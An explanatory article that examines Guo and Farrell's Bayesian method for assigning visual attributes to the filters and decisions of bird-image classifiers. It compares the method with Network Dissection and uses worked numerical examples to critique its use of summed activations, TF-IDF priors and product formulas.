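# Linking the filters and decisions of image classifiers to visual attributes by Bayesian inference

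## Filters, attributes and the probabilities that connect them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as one of 200 bird species. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers whose numerical weights come from training on labelled pictures. No programmer decides what an intermediate part of the network will respond to, so researchers have to find this out after training. One way is to show the network many pictures with known visual properties, record which parts become active on which pictures, and give each part a name such as "yellow crown". A family of methods uses statistical inference to give each candidate name a probability based on this evidence. *Semantic Network Interpretation* (Guo and Farrell, 2018) proposed a method of this kind and tried it on photographs of birds. Guo and Farrell (2022)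 is the workshop version of the same paper.

### The last layers of a classifier

Suppose the picture shows a warbler and the classifier is ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels and passes through a long series of convolutional layers, each containing filters. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input and outputs a map of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. The last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps (512 in the smaller ResNet-18), one per filter, each with only 7 × 7 positions. The layer's final operation, the ReLU, replaces every negative value in these maps with zero.

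The network then averages each map over its 49 positions. This step, global average pooling, comes from *Network In Network* (2013). It has no weights to learn, and it discards information about where in the picture the pattern appeared. For the warbler picture, the result is a list of 2,048 non-negative numbers, the pooled activations.

One more layer turns that list into a decision. For each class c the network computes a score

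S_c = w_1c F_1 + w_2c F_2 + … + w_mc F_m,

where F_k is the pooled activation of filter k and w_kc is a learned weight that ties filter k to class c. (A small constant per class usually joins the sum.) A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest score wins. Take three filters with pooled activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and let their weights for "Yellow Warbler" be 1.5, −1.0 and 0. They contribute 3.0, −0.5 and 0 to the score. The second filter is active and counts against the warbler; the third is active and makes no difference to it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, stress the same point for the earlier layers, where contributions take more work to compute: activations are never negative, yet a highly active filter can push the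 output down.

Because the score is a weighted sum, one can also add up the weighted maps before averaging them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did this in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to obtain, for each class, a heat map of the regions that raise its score. The heat map shows where the evidence is, but a bright patch on a bird's head could reflect the colour of the crown, the shape of the bill or a stripe through the eye. Attribute names are meant to specify which of these features the classifier is using.

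The same questions arise for things other than filters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any quantity inside a network that has a single value for each input. A unit can be a pooled filter, a neuron, or a direction in a layer (a fixed weighted mix of neurons).

### Attributes and where their labels come from

An attribute is a nameable visual property that an image has or lacks, such as "black throat". Connecting attributes with units requires a probing dataset, a set of images already labelled with their attributes. These labels come in two kinds.

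Image-level labels list what a picture contains. CUB-200-2011, the bird collection Guo and Farrell used, labels each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "has bill length: longer than head". The collection also has five captions per image, from which Guo and Farrell extracted 9,649 adjective-noun phrases. Pixel-level labels mark the region each attribute occupies. In Broden, a dataset described below, a single black pixel on a cat's leg can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

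Pixel-level labels take far more work to draw than image-level lists, but they show where each attribute appears. If a filter fires on the head of a bird with a black throat and yellow feet, a pixel mask rules out the feet, while an image-level list can't distinguish between the two attributes. Captions have a further weakness because their writers may not mention a black throat even when the bird has one.

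### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors of all competing hypotheses sum to one.

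Suppose that a filter responds to exactly one of two attributes, "black throat" or "yellow crown", with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. It then responds strongly to a photograph of a bird that has a yellow crown and no black throat. Such a response has probability 0.8 if the filter detects yellow crowns and 0.1 if it detects black throats. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the crown and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the throat. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.31, gives posteriors of about 0.77 and 0.23, so this one photograph has made "yellow crown" the more probable attribute.

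The next photograph shows a bird with both attributes, and the filter fires again. Both hypotheses give this response the same probability, so the posteriors stay at 0.77 and 0.23, and more such photographs would not change them. The posteriors sum to one because the example assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, so the sum is not evidence that the filter responds to only one attribute. They would still sum to one if the filter responded to both.

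### The two-by-two table

Most measures of how well an attribute fits a unit start from four counts. For example, 100 of 1,000 bird photographs might show a black throat, and a unit might count as active on the 50 photographs where its value is highest.

| | Black throat | No black throat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unit not active | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

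- P(attribute | active), the share of active images that show the attribute, is 40/50 = 0.80.
- P(active | attribute), the share of images with the attribute that activate the unit, is 40/100 = 0.40.
- IoU, or intersection over union, divides the cases where both are present by the cases where at least one is: 40/(40 + 10 + 60) = 0.36.
- Accuracy is the share of images on which unit and attribute agree: (40 + 890)/1,000 = 0.93.
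- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random image with the attribute activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counting half. From the table alone it is the average of 40/100 and 890/900, or 0.69. Normally one computes it from the raw activations, which need no cut-off.

By Bayes' rule, P(attribute | active) = P(active | attribute) × P(attribute) / P(active) = 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 0.80, where 0.10 is the share of images with the attribute and 0.05 is the share that activate the unit. Papers use different names for these two conditional probabilities. Oikarinen and colleagues call P(attribute | active) recall because they treat the attribute as a prediction of the unit's activity. Others call it precision because they treat the unit's activity as a prediction of the attribute.

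Either probability can mislead on its own. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a "pets" unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" is far too broad but has a P(attribute | active) of 1, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but each has a P(active | attribute) of 1. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

Accuracy and AUROC have a different weakness, which is that both can be high even when a unit matches a rare attribute poorly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have the attribute, and a unit fires on all 10 and on 90 others. Accuracy is 0.91 and AUROC is 0.95, but 90% of the images that activate the unit lack the attribute, and the IoU is only 0.10. This is a serious drawback because attributes in a vocabulary of thousands of phrases are usually rare.

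### Network Dissection: one label per filter

Guo and Farrell set their probabilities against an existing method that gave each filter a single name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built the Broden dataset by merging several collections of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them drawn pixel by pixel, and then generated a colour label for every pixel from a list of eleven common colour names. The method treats each filter as if it were trying to outline each attribute, and it needs no training:

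1. Run every image through the network and collect the filter's maps.
2. Find the value that the filter exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the attribute masks and keep the regions above that value.
4. For each attribute, add up over the images the pixels where region and mask overlap, and divide by the pixels that either one covers. This is the IoU again, with pixels in place of images.
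5. Give the filter the attribute with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and notes that nothing in the method's description justifies it. Scores are low partly because step 2 lets a filter mark only 0.5% of positions. Such a filter cannot score above about 0.05 on an attribute that covers a tenth of the pixels, however accurately it tracks that attribute. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other cut-offs change the number of labelled filters but not the ranking of networks. That answers the criticism well for comparing networks, which was their aim, but less well for trusting the label on a particular filter.

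People found many of the names apt. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The results for both layers cover only filters whose description people could agree on. A second experiment tested whether single filters are the right things to name. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information and a classifier can undo it, yet the number of distinct attributes with a matching unit fell by 80%. This suggests that training places nameable patterns on individual filters more often than chance would.

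A filter may detect several attributes, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, but their analysis keeps only the top-ranked label for each filter. A filter with an IoU of 0.060 for "black throat" and 0.058 for "black crown" is therefore labelled "black throat", and the near-tie is lost. There are also too few filters for each attribute to have its own. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give every concept its own orthogonal direction. Guo and Farrell's 9,649 phrases include many near-synonyms, but ResNet-18 has only 512 filters to represent them. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated attributes.

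Guo and Farrell therefore replace each filter's single name with a filter-attribute distribution, a set of probabilities over all attributes that they compute from pooled activations and image-level captions. A full list of IoU scores would preserve the lower-ranked attributes just as well. The distribution puts every filter on a common scale and requires no pixel masks, but its probabilities have a fixed total, so a higher probability for one attribute leaves less for the others.

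### Correlating, detecting and using

"This filter is a black-throat filter" can mean three things. The weakest is that the filter tends to be more active when the attribute is present. A stronger claim is that the filter detects the attribute, so that its activation can be used to tell, with tolerable error, whether the attribute is present. The third is that the classifier uses the attribute to reach its decision.

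Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show how far the first claim can be from the second. One AlexNet unit looks like a Monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are Monarchs. But the dataset held 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so at that threshold the unit misses 95% of them, and its activation is exactly zero on 72 of them. Gale and colleagues concede that where detection begins is partly a matter of terminology. They mention a reasonable bar, that hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms, which means P(active | attribute) and P(attribute | active) must both exceed one half. The black-throat unit in the table has values of 0.40 and 0.80, so it correlates with its attribute but does not detect it by this standard.

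A unit can detect a class with high balanced accuracy even when most of the images above its threshold don't belong to that class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that learned to respond to airplanes in a network trained only to recognise scenes. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 object classes, the unit separates the two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else. That is impressive for a network that never saw an airplane label, but if both rates are 85.6% and the classes are of equal size, only about one in 85 images above the threshold is from an airplane class.

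A filter can detect an attribute without affecting the network's decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read an attribute from a network's activations, can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In the warbler example, the filter with weight zero could detect throats perfectly and still contribute nothing to the warbler's score.

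Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. Bau and colleagues set the output of units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier to zero and measured how well it still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important units, which dissection had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy over all scene classes. Keeping only those 20 of the layer's 512 units gave an accuracy of 77.7% on ski resorts.

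This is strong evidence that the classifier uses those units for ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it uses snow. If the "snow" unit really responds to any large white area, removing the unit would do the same damage. Settling this requires removing the snow from the picture while keeping the whiteness, then checking whether the score falls. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends such counterfactual images for this purpose, though they are harder to obtain than ordinary labelled photographs.

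## Computing a distribution over attributes for each filter

If the photographs that strongly activate a filter tend to show yellow heads, "yellow head" is a reasonable description of that filter. Guo and Farrell use Bayes' rule to quantify how well each attribute describes each filter.

The formula adds the activations of different images in the first version of the preprint, *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), and multiplies them in the later version, *Semantic Network Interpretation* (Guo and Farrell). The first version dates from 2018, despite the year on its copyright line.

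### The birds and their captions

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how they built the CUB-200-2011 collection. They searched Flickr for 200 bird species, had several workers on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks) check each result, and kept 11,788 photographs, about 60 for most species. Workers then answered 28 questions about each bird, such as the colour of its belly, and their answers make up the 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers per image also marked the positions of 15 body parts. Guo and Farrell give the split as 5,997 training and 5,797 test images, which is six more than the collection holds. The standard split, as listed by the software library TensorFlow, is 5,994 and 5,794.

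Guo and Farrell concede that the 312 attributes may be more accurate than captions, but they chose captions because people's own descriptions are more varied and detailed. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) collected the captions for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, with ten sentences per photograph. They asked workers to write at least ten words about the bird's appearance and to leave out its species, its actions and the background. A diagram of a bird's parts helped workers who were not birdwatchers. The figure of five captions per image probably comes from *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, a companion paper by Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) that used five and that Guo and colleagues cite.

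Guo and Farrell found their 9,649 adjective-noun phrases by tagging each word's part of speech. Near-synonyms are easy to find among these phrases, which they call "independent". Guo and colleagues print three captions that seem to describe one bird. One mentions "red cheek patches" and another "a red malar strip", a birdwatcher's term for a mark beside the throat, and the algorithm treats these two names as separate attributes. Only one of the three captions mentions a black throat.

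### From activations to probabilities

For one filter, the version that adds works as follows:

1. Run every photograph through a trained ResNet and record the filter's pooled activation on each.
2. For each attribute, find the photographs whose captions mention it.
3. Add up the filter's activations on those photographs.
4. Multiply the total by a weight called TF-IDF, which is higher for rarer phrases.
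5. Divide each attribute's score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to one.

The result is the filter-attribute distribution. For ResNet-50, it is a table of 2,048 filters by 9,649 attributes, or almost 20 million numbers. Most of the computation is a single large matrix multiplication.

The derivation begins with Bayes' rule, in the form

P(t | f) ∝ P(f | t) × P(t),

where f stands for the filter being active, t for the attribute, and ∝ for "is proportional to". Only pixels enter the network, so there is no direct way to measure how an attribute affects a filter. Guo and colleagues therefore bring in the images as hidden variables, meaning quantities that link two others and that one sums over:

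P(f | t) = Σ_j P(f | x_j, t) × P(x_j | t),

where x_j is image number j. This is a standard identity of probability theory. It says that the chance of activation given the attribute is an average over the images that might show the attribute. Three substitutions then turn it into the recipe above. The pooled activation on x_j replaces P(f | x_j, t), a 1 or a 0 replaces P(x_j | t) depending on whether the captions mention the attribute, and TF-IDF replaces P(t).

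To see what each substitution does, suppose a filter has activations of 9, 8, 7, 1, 1 and 1 on six images. The captions mention a yellow head for images 1 and 2, a black beak for all six, and a long neck for image 4. TF is 1, and IDF uses the natural logarithm.

| | Yellow head | Black beak | Long neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the attribute | 1, 2 | 1 to 6 | 4 |
| Sum of activations | 17 | 27 | 1 |
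| Mean activation | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| IDF | 1.10 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Sum × IDF | 18.7 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Product of activations | 72 | 504 | 1 |
| Product after dividing all activations by ten | 0.72 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

The full calculation gives "yellow head" a probability of 0.91, "long neck" 0.09 and "black beak" 0. It makes sense that "yellow head" ranks first, since the filter is very active on both yellow-headed birds and on only one other bird. But without the TF-IDF weight, "black beak" would have ranked first, and "long neck" gets 0.09 even though the filter barely responds to the only long-necked bird.

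### Totals instead of averages

"Black beak" has the highest sum because of the way Guo and colleagues fill in P(x_j | t). For a given attribute, the probabilities of all the images must add up to one. If 100 photographs show a yellow head, each should get 1/100, and step 3 would produce the filter's mean activation on them. Guo and colleagues give each photograph a 1, so step 3 produces a total, which grows with the number of photographs. "Black beak" has the highest total only because every bird has one. Its mean is 4.5, the same as the filter's average over all six images, so knowing that a bird has a black beak doesn't help predict when this filter is active.

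If an attribute occurs in only one photograph, its mean is a single activation, so one unusually high value can put an odd phrase at the top of the list. Ranking by totals instead guards against this but favours common attributes.

The activations are not probabilities either, so Guo and colleagues pass them through a "normalization function", which they don't specify. Dividing by a constant would make no difference, because step 5 cancels the constant. A softmax over the six images, which exponentiates the activations first, would cut the share of "long neck" from 9% to about 0.04%. The ranking would be the same, but any result calculated from the probabilities themselves, such as the number of attributes a filter represents, would be different.

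### TF-IDF in place of a prior

TF-IDF comes from document search. TF, the term frequency, is the number of times a phrase occurs in one document, here the caption file of one image. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of documents to the number that contain the phrase. According to the Stanford NLP textbook page, rarer terms therefore have a higher IDF, and the base of the logarithm does not affect rankings.

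In *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, Robertson traces inverse document frequency (IDF) to 1972 and reviews attempts to explain why it works. He finds the information-theoretic explanations problematic but sees good theoretical support in the traditional probabilistic model of retrieval. That support concerns finding documents, so one would need a separate argument to show that IDF is a good prior for what a filter has learned.

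A prior P(t) should be the probability, before anyone looks at the activations, that the attribute describes the filter. IDF is not a probability, and it can exceed one, as it does for "long neck". Rescaling can fix that, but the larger problem is that IDF rises as a phrase becomes less likely to occur. If a phrase occurs in a fraction p of the caption files, its IDF is log(1/p), which measures how surprising or informative the phrase is.

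Guo and Farrell want this effect because, they argue, "small bird" carries less information than "orange beak" and so deserves less weight. This is defensible as a rough guess about the network, since a classifier that must separate 200 species gains little from detecting that a bird is small. But rare phrases are not always useful. The companion paper by Reed and colleagues prints a caption that calls a bird "this magnificent fellow". "Magnificent fellow" is an adjective-noun phrase and almost certainly rare, so IDF would rank it above "black throat". A phrase that occurs in every caption file has an IDF of zero and therefore a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

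Guo and Farrell's formula also uses one TF-IDF value per attribute, but TF is defined for a phrase in a particular caption file, and they don't explain how they reduce the many values to one. A diagram caption in their paper suggests that they may weight each image separately, so that a photograph counts for more if several of its captions mention the attribute. This would be sensible, but it would make TF-IDF part of the evidence rather than a prior.

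The combined effect of totals and IDF is easy to work out when TF is 1. If n of N images have an attribute, its total is n times its mean activation, so

score = mean activation × n × ln(N/n).

The factor n × ln(N/n) depends only on how common the phrase is. It rises until the phrase occurs in about 37% of the images, then falls to zero when the phrase occurs in all of them. With 11,788 images, the factor is about 71 for a phrase in 10 images and about 2,467 for a phrase in 1,000, so the rarer phrase needs a mean activation about 35 times as high to get the same score. IDF lowers the scores of phrases that occur in almost every image, but below 37% a more common phrase still has an advantage.

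This can put an irrelevant attribute first. Suppose a filter's mean activation is 8 on 100 photographs of yellow-headed birds and 1 on 3,000 photographs of white-bellied birds, and 1 is also its usual level on everything else. The score is about 3,816 for "yellow head" and 4,105 for "white belly", so "white belly" ranks first even though the filter is eight times as active on yellow heads.

Guo and Farrell report that "black crown" is the most frequent attribute in the captions and is among the top ten attributes of more filters than any other attribute. The formula would tend to produce this result even if few filters responded specifically to black crowns. But many filters may do so, since a black crown may help to tell species apart. Comparing each filter's mean activation on birds with and without black crowns would help to decide between these explanations.

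### Adding or multiplying

In the later text, Guo and Farrell write the likelihood as a product over all images:

P(f | t) ∝ Π_j P(f | x_j, t) × P(x_j, t),

where P(x_j, t) is again 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Taken literally, this equation gives every attribute a score of zero. One zero factor makes a whole product zero, so an attribute drops out as soon as a single photograph lacks it. Only an attribute that every photograph has would survive, and its IDF is zero.

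The argument that follows the equation fits a sum. Guo and Farrell write that images without the attribute are "zeroed out", and they conclude that P(f | t) is proportional to a sum over the remaining images. That is right for a sum, where a zero term changes nothing. But their final formula has a product sign again, this time only over the images that have the attribute:

P(t | f) ∝ TF-IDF(t) × Π_j (activation on image j).

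This version avoids the automatic zeros, but its results depend on the unit of measurement. In the example, the products are 72 for "yellow head" and 504 for "black beak". If we divide all the activations by ten, the products become 0.72 and about 0.0005, and the order reverses, because the first product is divided by ten twice and the second six times. If we added the activations instead, each attribute's total would be divided by ten only once, and step 5 would cancel that factor.

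The choice of unit is arbitrary. Dividing a filter's output by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten does not change the classifier's decisions, so it should not change the description of the filter either. Including IDF removes "black beak" from the example but does not solve the problem, because "yellow head" then leads "long neck" by 44 to 1 before the division and by 4.4 to 1 after it. The product also fails if the filter has an activation of zero on any photograph with the attribute, because the whole product is then zero.

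The published results look more like the output of a sum than of a product. If most activations were below one, a product would favour phrases that occur in a single photograph. If most were above one, the most common phrases would rank first by enormous margins for nearly every filter. The top attributes that Guo and Farrell report are instead familiar phrases that differ between filters, so the product signs are probably an error in the write-up.

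If each image is a separate piece of evidence, Bayesian inference does multiply the probabilities of the filter's responses under each hypothesis. For the six images, we can count the filter as firing on images 1 to 3 and assume that it detects exactly one of the three attributes. We also assume that it fires with probability 0.8 when its attribute is present and 0.1 when it's absent.

For "yellow head", the two images with the attribute contribute a factor of 0.8 each. Image 3, where the filter fires without a yellow head, contributes 0.1, and the three images where the filter does not fire contribute 0.9 each. The product is about 0.047. The same calculation gives about 0.0041 for "black beak" and 0.00016 for "long neck". With equal priors, the posteriors are about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.003.

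Unlike Guo and Farrell's formula, this calculation also uses the images that lack an attribute. Image 3 counts against "yellow head", while the filter's failure to activate on images 4 to 6 counts in favour of it. "Black beak" scores low because the filter does not activate on three black-beaked birds, so the calculation needs no special weight for rare phrases.

Multiplying likelihoods across images makes the result overconfident. If one attribute predicts the filter's response just 1% better per image than another, the odds in its favour exceed 10^50 to one over 11,788 independent images. Almost all the probability would go to a single attribute, even for a filter that responds to several, and Guo and Farrell introduced the distribution to avoid this. Summing across images leaves room for several attributes, but the resulting numbers are shares of a score and no longer posterior probabilities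 in the usual sense.

### What the shares mean

An image can have several attributes at once, such as a bird's yellow head and black beak. Dividing the scores by their total nevertheless makes them look like the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the faces of a die. Robertson makes a related point about document search in *On event spaces and probabilistic models in information retrieval*. A probabilistic model needs an event space, which is a definite set of possible outcomes, and one-to-many relations do not fit easily into the traditional kind. The relation between a photograph and its attributes is one-to-many.

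One valid event space comes from picking an image with probability proportional to the filter's activation, then picking one of that image's attributes at random. This splits each image's activation among its attributes, so image 1 contributes 4.5 each to "yellow head" and "black beak". The results for the six images are 0.31 for "yellow head", 0.67 for "black beak" and 0.02 for "long neck". These are real probabilities, but they show which phrases accompany active images, and "black beak" ranks first only because it is so common. Guo and colleagues instead credit each attribute with the full activation, so photographs with more attributes have more influence on the distribution.

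Earlier research on captioned pictures used complete probability models. Jordan and a colleague at Berkeley described three models of the joint distribution of images and captions, and tested them partly by the probability they assigned to data held back from training. Guo and Farrell's formula can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict activations.

The shares also don't show whether a filter has several attributes or whether we are unsure which one it has. Guo and colleagues give the example of a filter that is likely to detect both "blue head" and "black head". A distribution that gives each a probability of one half could describe a filter that responds to both colours, or a filter that responds to only one when the evidence doesn't show which.

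### Credit within a photograph

The remaining step is to assume that P(f | x_j, t) = P(f | x_j), meaning that a filter's activation does not depend on the attribute once the image is given. This is exactly true of the activation itself, because the network computes it from the pixels and does not use what somebody wrote about the image.

But Guo and Farrell also describe P(f | x_j, t) as the likelihood that the image and the attribute are the reason for the activation. They acknowledge that the assumption is false under this reading, because the formula credits attributes of the feet as much as attributes of the head even when the filter's map is active only on the head. In the example, image 1 adds 9 each to "yellow head" and "black beak", whichever caused the response.

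As a remedy, Guo and colleagues suggest giving more weight to attributes of the body part where the map is strongest. CUB-200-2011 already has the necessary part positions, but they decided against using them because the method would then need extra annotations on every new dataset. That is a fair reason if the aim is a general method, but they could easily have compared the distributions with and without part positions on CUB-200-2011 as a check.

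Each cell of the 7 × 7 map corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph, so the check could have separated a head from feet, but often not a crown from a beak. It could never have separated the colour of a crown from its shape, because both are in the same position.

### What a "joint consensus" can average out

Guo and Farrell argue that the equal credit does little harm in practice because the "joint consensus" of all the images boosts true attributes and suppresses false ones. This idea predates their method, and Jamieson and co-authors describe a large body of work that learns which words go with which visual features from cluttered pictures and captions full of irrelevant words. Crowd workers accepted most of the top attributes that Guo and Farrell's method produced, so the consensus clearly helps.

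Averaging over many photographs works best at ruling out attributes that appear with the true one only by chance. Suppose that a filter has an activation of 10 on birds with black throats and 1 on all others. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a black throat and 200 show yellow feet, and the two attributes are unrelated, so 20 photographs show both. In any one of those 20, the activation counts equally toward both attributes. Over the whole set, the mean activation is 10 for black throats but only 1.9 for yellow feet, which equals the filter's average over all photographs and so indicates no association.

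With summed activations, though, yellow feet still score more than a quarter as much as black throats. The totals are 1,000 for black throats and 380 for yellow feet, which become about 2,303 and 612 after multiplication by IDF. More photographs would not help, because ten times as many in the same proportions would multiply both scores by ten. Activations are never negative, so an irrelevant attribute always gains some score and never loses any. With 9,649 attributes, these scores can add up to a large part of the distribution.

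A simple change would remove them: subtracting the filter's average activation before adding. Black throats would then score 810 and yellow feet 0. In the six-image example, the scores become 8 for "yellow head", 0 for "black beak" and −3.5 for "long neck", which summarize the data better than any row of the table. The negative score means that the filter is less active than usual on the long-necked bird. However, with negative scores, we can no longer get probabilities by dividing each score by the total.

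Averaging can't correct errors that are in the same direction in every photograph. If caption writers randomly omit black throats, the attribute's mean activation stays about the same, but its total falls. If mentions in the 1,000 photographs drop from 100 to 50, the attribute loses about 35% of its score even though its IDF rises and the filter hasn't changed. If writers mention a black throat mainly when it stands out against a pale breast, the mean shifts too, because mentions now depend on contrast as well as colour. More captions written in the same way would repeat the bias. Similarly, more photographs can't separate attributes that always occur together.

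A consensus also cannot reveal an attribute that is missing from the vocabulary. Reed and colleagues told their workers not to describe the background, so few captions will mention water or branches. A filter that responds to open water would be most active on photographs of swimming birds, and the algorithm would assign it the attributes people used to describe those birds, such as "long neck". Because the scores always add up to one, the filter would still get a complete distribution over the wrong attributes.

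## From filters to the attributes behind one decision

A filter-attribute distribution describes how a filter behaves over a collection of photographs. Explaining why a network classified a particular bird as a Yellow Warbler takes a further step, because all 2,048 filters feed into that decision. Guo and Farrell average the filters' distributions, giving more weight to the filters that did more to raise the Yellow Warbler score. The result is the decision-attribute distribution, a set of probabilities over attributes for one image and one class. Guo and Farrell call it the class-attribute distribution.

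### Averaging the filters' descriptions

The derivation treats the filters as hidden variables, just as the earlier one treated the images:

P(t | x, c) = Σ_k P(t | f_k) × P(f_k | x, c).

Here t is an attribute, x the image, c the class and f_k the k-th filter. The first factor comes from the filter's distribution, and the second is the filter's importance for this decision. Guo and colleagues compute the importance from F_k × w_kc, the pooled activation times the class weight, which equals the filter's contribution to the class score. They then apply another "normalization function", which they don't specify.

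Take the three filters from the earlier warbler example, add a fourth, and suppose that there are only three attributes.

| | Activation | Weight for warbler | Contribution | Yellow crown | Short beak | Black throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Filter 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Filter 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filter 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

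This calculation leaves out filter 2 for now. Filters 1 and 4 contribute 3.0 and 1.0, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and filter 3 has no weight. "Yellow crown" gets a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, "short beak" gets 0.275, and "black throat" gets 0.10.

The formula uses P(t | f_k) where a full derivation would have P(t | f_k, x, c). This assumes that a filter represents the same attributes in every photograph, so an explanation can include an attribute that the bird doesn't have. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a black crown is given as a reason for "Great Grey Shrike", but that species has a grey crown and a black mask through the eye. A filter for black markings on the head may well have responded to the mask, but its description is the same whichever marking activated it. Guo and Farrell stress that they want to report the network's reasons, not predict the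 bird's attributes. That aim justifies leaving out a real attribute that the network ignores, but it doesn't justify including a black crown, which can't have activated a filter because it isn't in the picture.

Averaging also favours attributes that have a small probability in many filters. If 100 filters have equal weight and one of them gives "red eye" a probability of 0.5, that filter adds only 0.005 to the average. An attribute with a probability of 0.01 in every filter averages 0.01, twice as much. Common phrases tend to have such probabilities, since summed activations always give them some score. Four of the six example sentences in the first version mention a black crown, the most frequent attribute in the captions, but some of those birds do have black crowns, so the count is only weak evidence of the problem.

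### Sentences, classes and pairs of classes

A template turns the distribution into a sentence of the form "This is a [class] because it has [attribute 1], [attribute 2]," and so on. Guo and colleagues use the top five attributes. They decided against training a second network to write the sentences because it would have added its own uncertainty.

They also merge adjectives that share a noun, which produces phrases such as "brown and red crown". This phrase could describe a crown with two colours, or it could combine "brown crown" and "red crown" from filters that cannot distinguish between the two.

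To describe a class instead of a single image, Guo and colleagues drop the activations and weight each filter by w_kc alone. They suggest that such descriptions could teach people to tell similar species apart, since networks often do this better than non-experts. But the scale of w_kc is arbitrary. Dividing a filter's activations by ten and multiplying its class weights by ten changes no prediction, yet it makes the filter count ten times as much in the description. The product F_k × w_kc stays the same under this rescaling, so averaging it over the photographs of a species would give a sounder description.

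Guo and colleagues compare two classes by computing both distributions for the same image. In their hypothetical example, both birds have long beaks, but one class is associated with a green crown and the other with a blue one. This comparison is closer to how birdwatchers reason. In the paper's opening example, a knowledgeable person identifies an Anna's Hummingbird partly because the Broad-tailed Hummingbird lacks a red crown.

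### Three mistakes about birds

Guo and Farrell used these comparisons to find out why a network had misclassified photographs. They describe three patterns of failure, with one example of each.

| Label in the dataset | Network's answer | Attributes for the label | Attributes for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree Sparrow | Chipping Sparrow | black throat, white breast, short beak, brown and red crown | long tail, white breast, short beak, brown and red crown |
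| Seaside Sparrow | Blue Grosbeak | brown and yellow crown, black throat, yellow eyebrow, short beak | brown and blue crown, black throat, short beak, blue head |
| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | Yellow Warbler | bright yellow breast, red crown, gray head | red and yellow body, yellow crown, yellow head, yellow breast |

In the first case, Guo and Farrell conclude that the network wrongly treats a long tail as a distinguishing feature. The real differences are small. An American Tree Sparrow has a spot on the breast, a two-coloured bill and a reddish-brown stripe through the eye, while a Chipping Sparrow's eye stripe is black. None of these features appears in either list. Guo and Farrell say that failing to find the right features is the most common source of errors, but they don't report how many errors they assigned to each pattern.

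The lists are weak evidence that the tail determined the decision. Three of the four entries are the same for both sparrows, so they explain why the bird scored well as either species but not why one scored higher. An attribute can also strongly affect the choice while holding the same rank in both lists. For example, "brown crown" could rank first for both sparrows with a total of 3.0 for one and 2.0 for the other. A direct test would be to switch off the filters most associated with long tails and see whether the network's answer changes.

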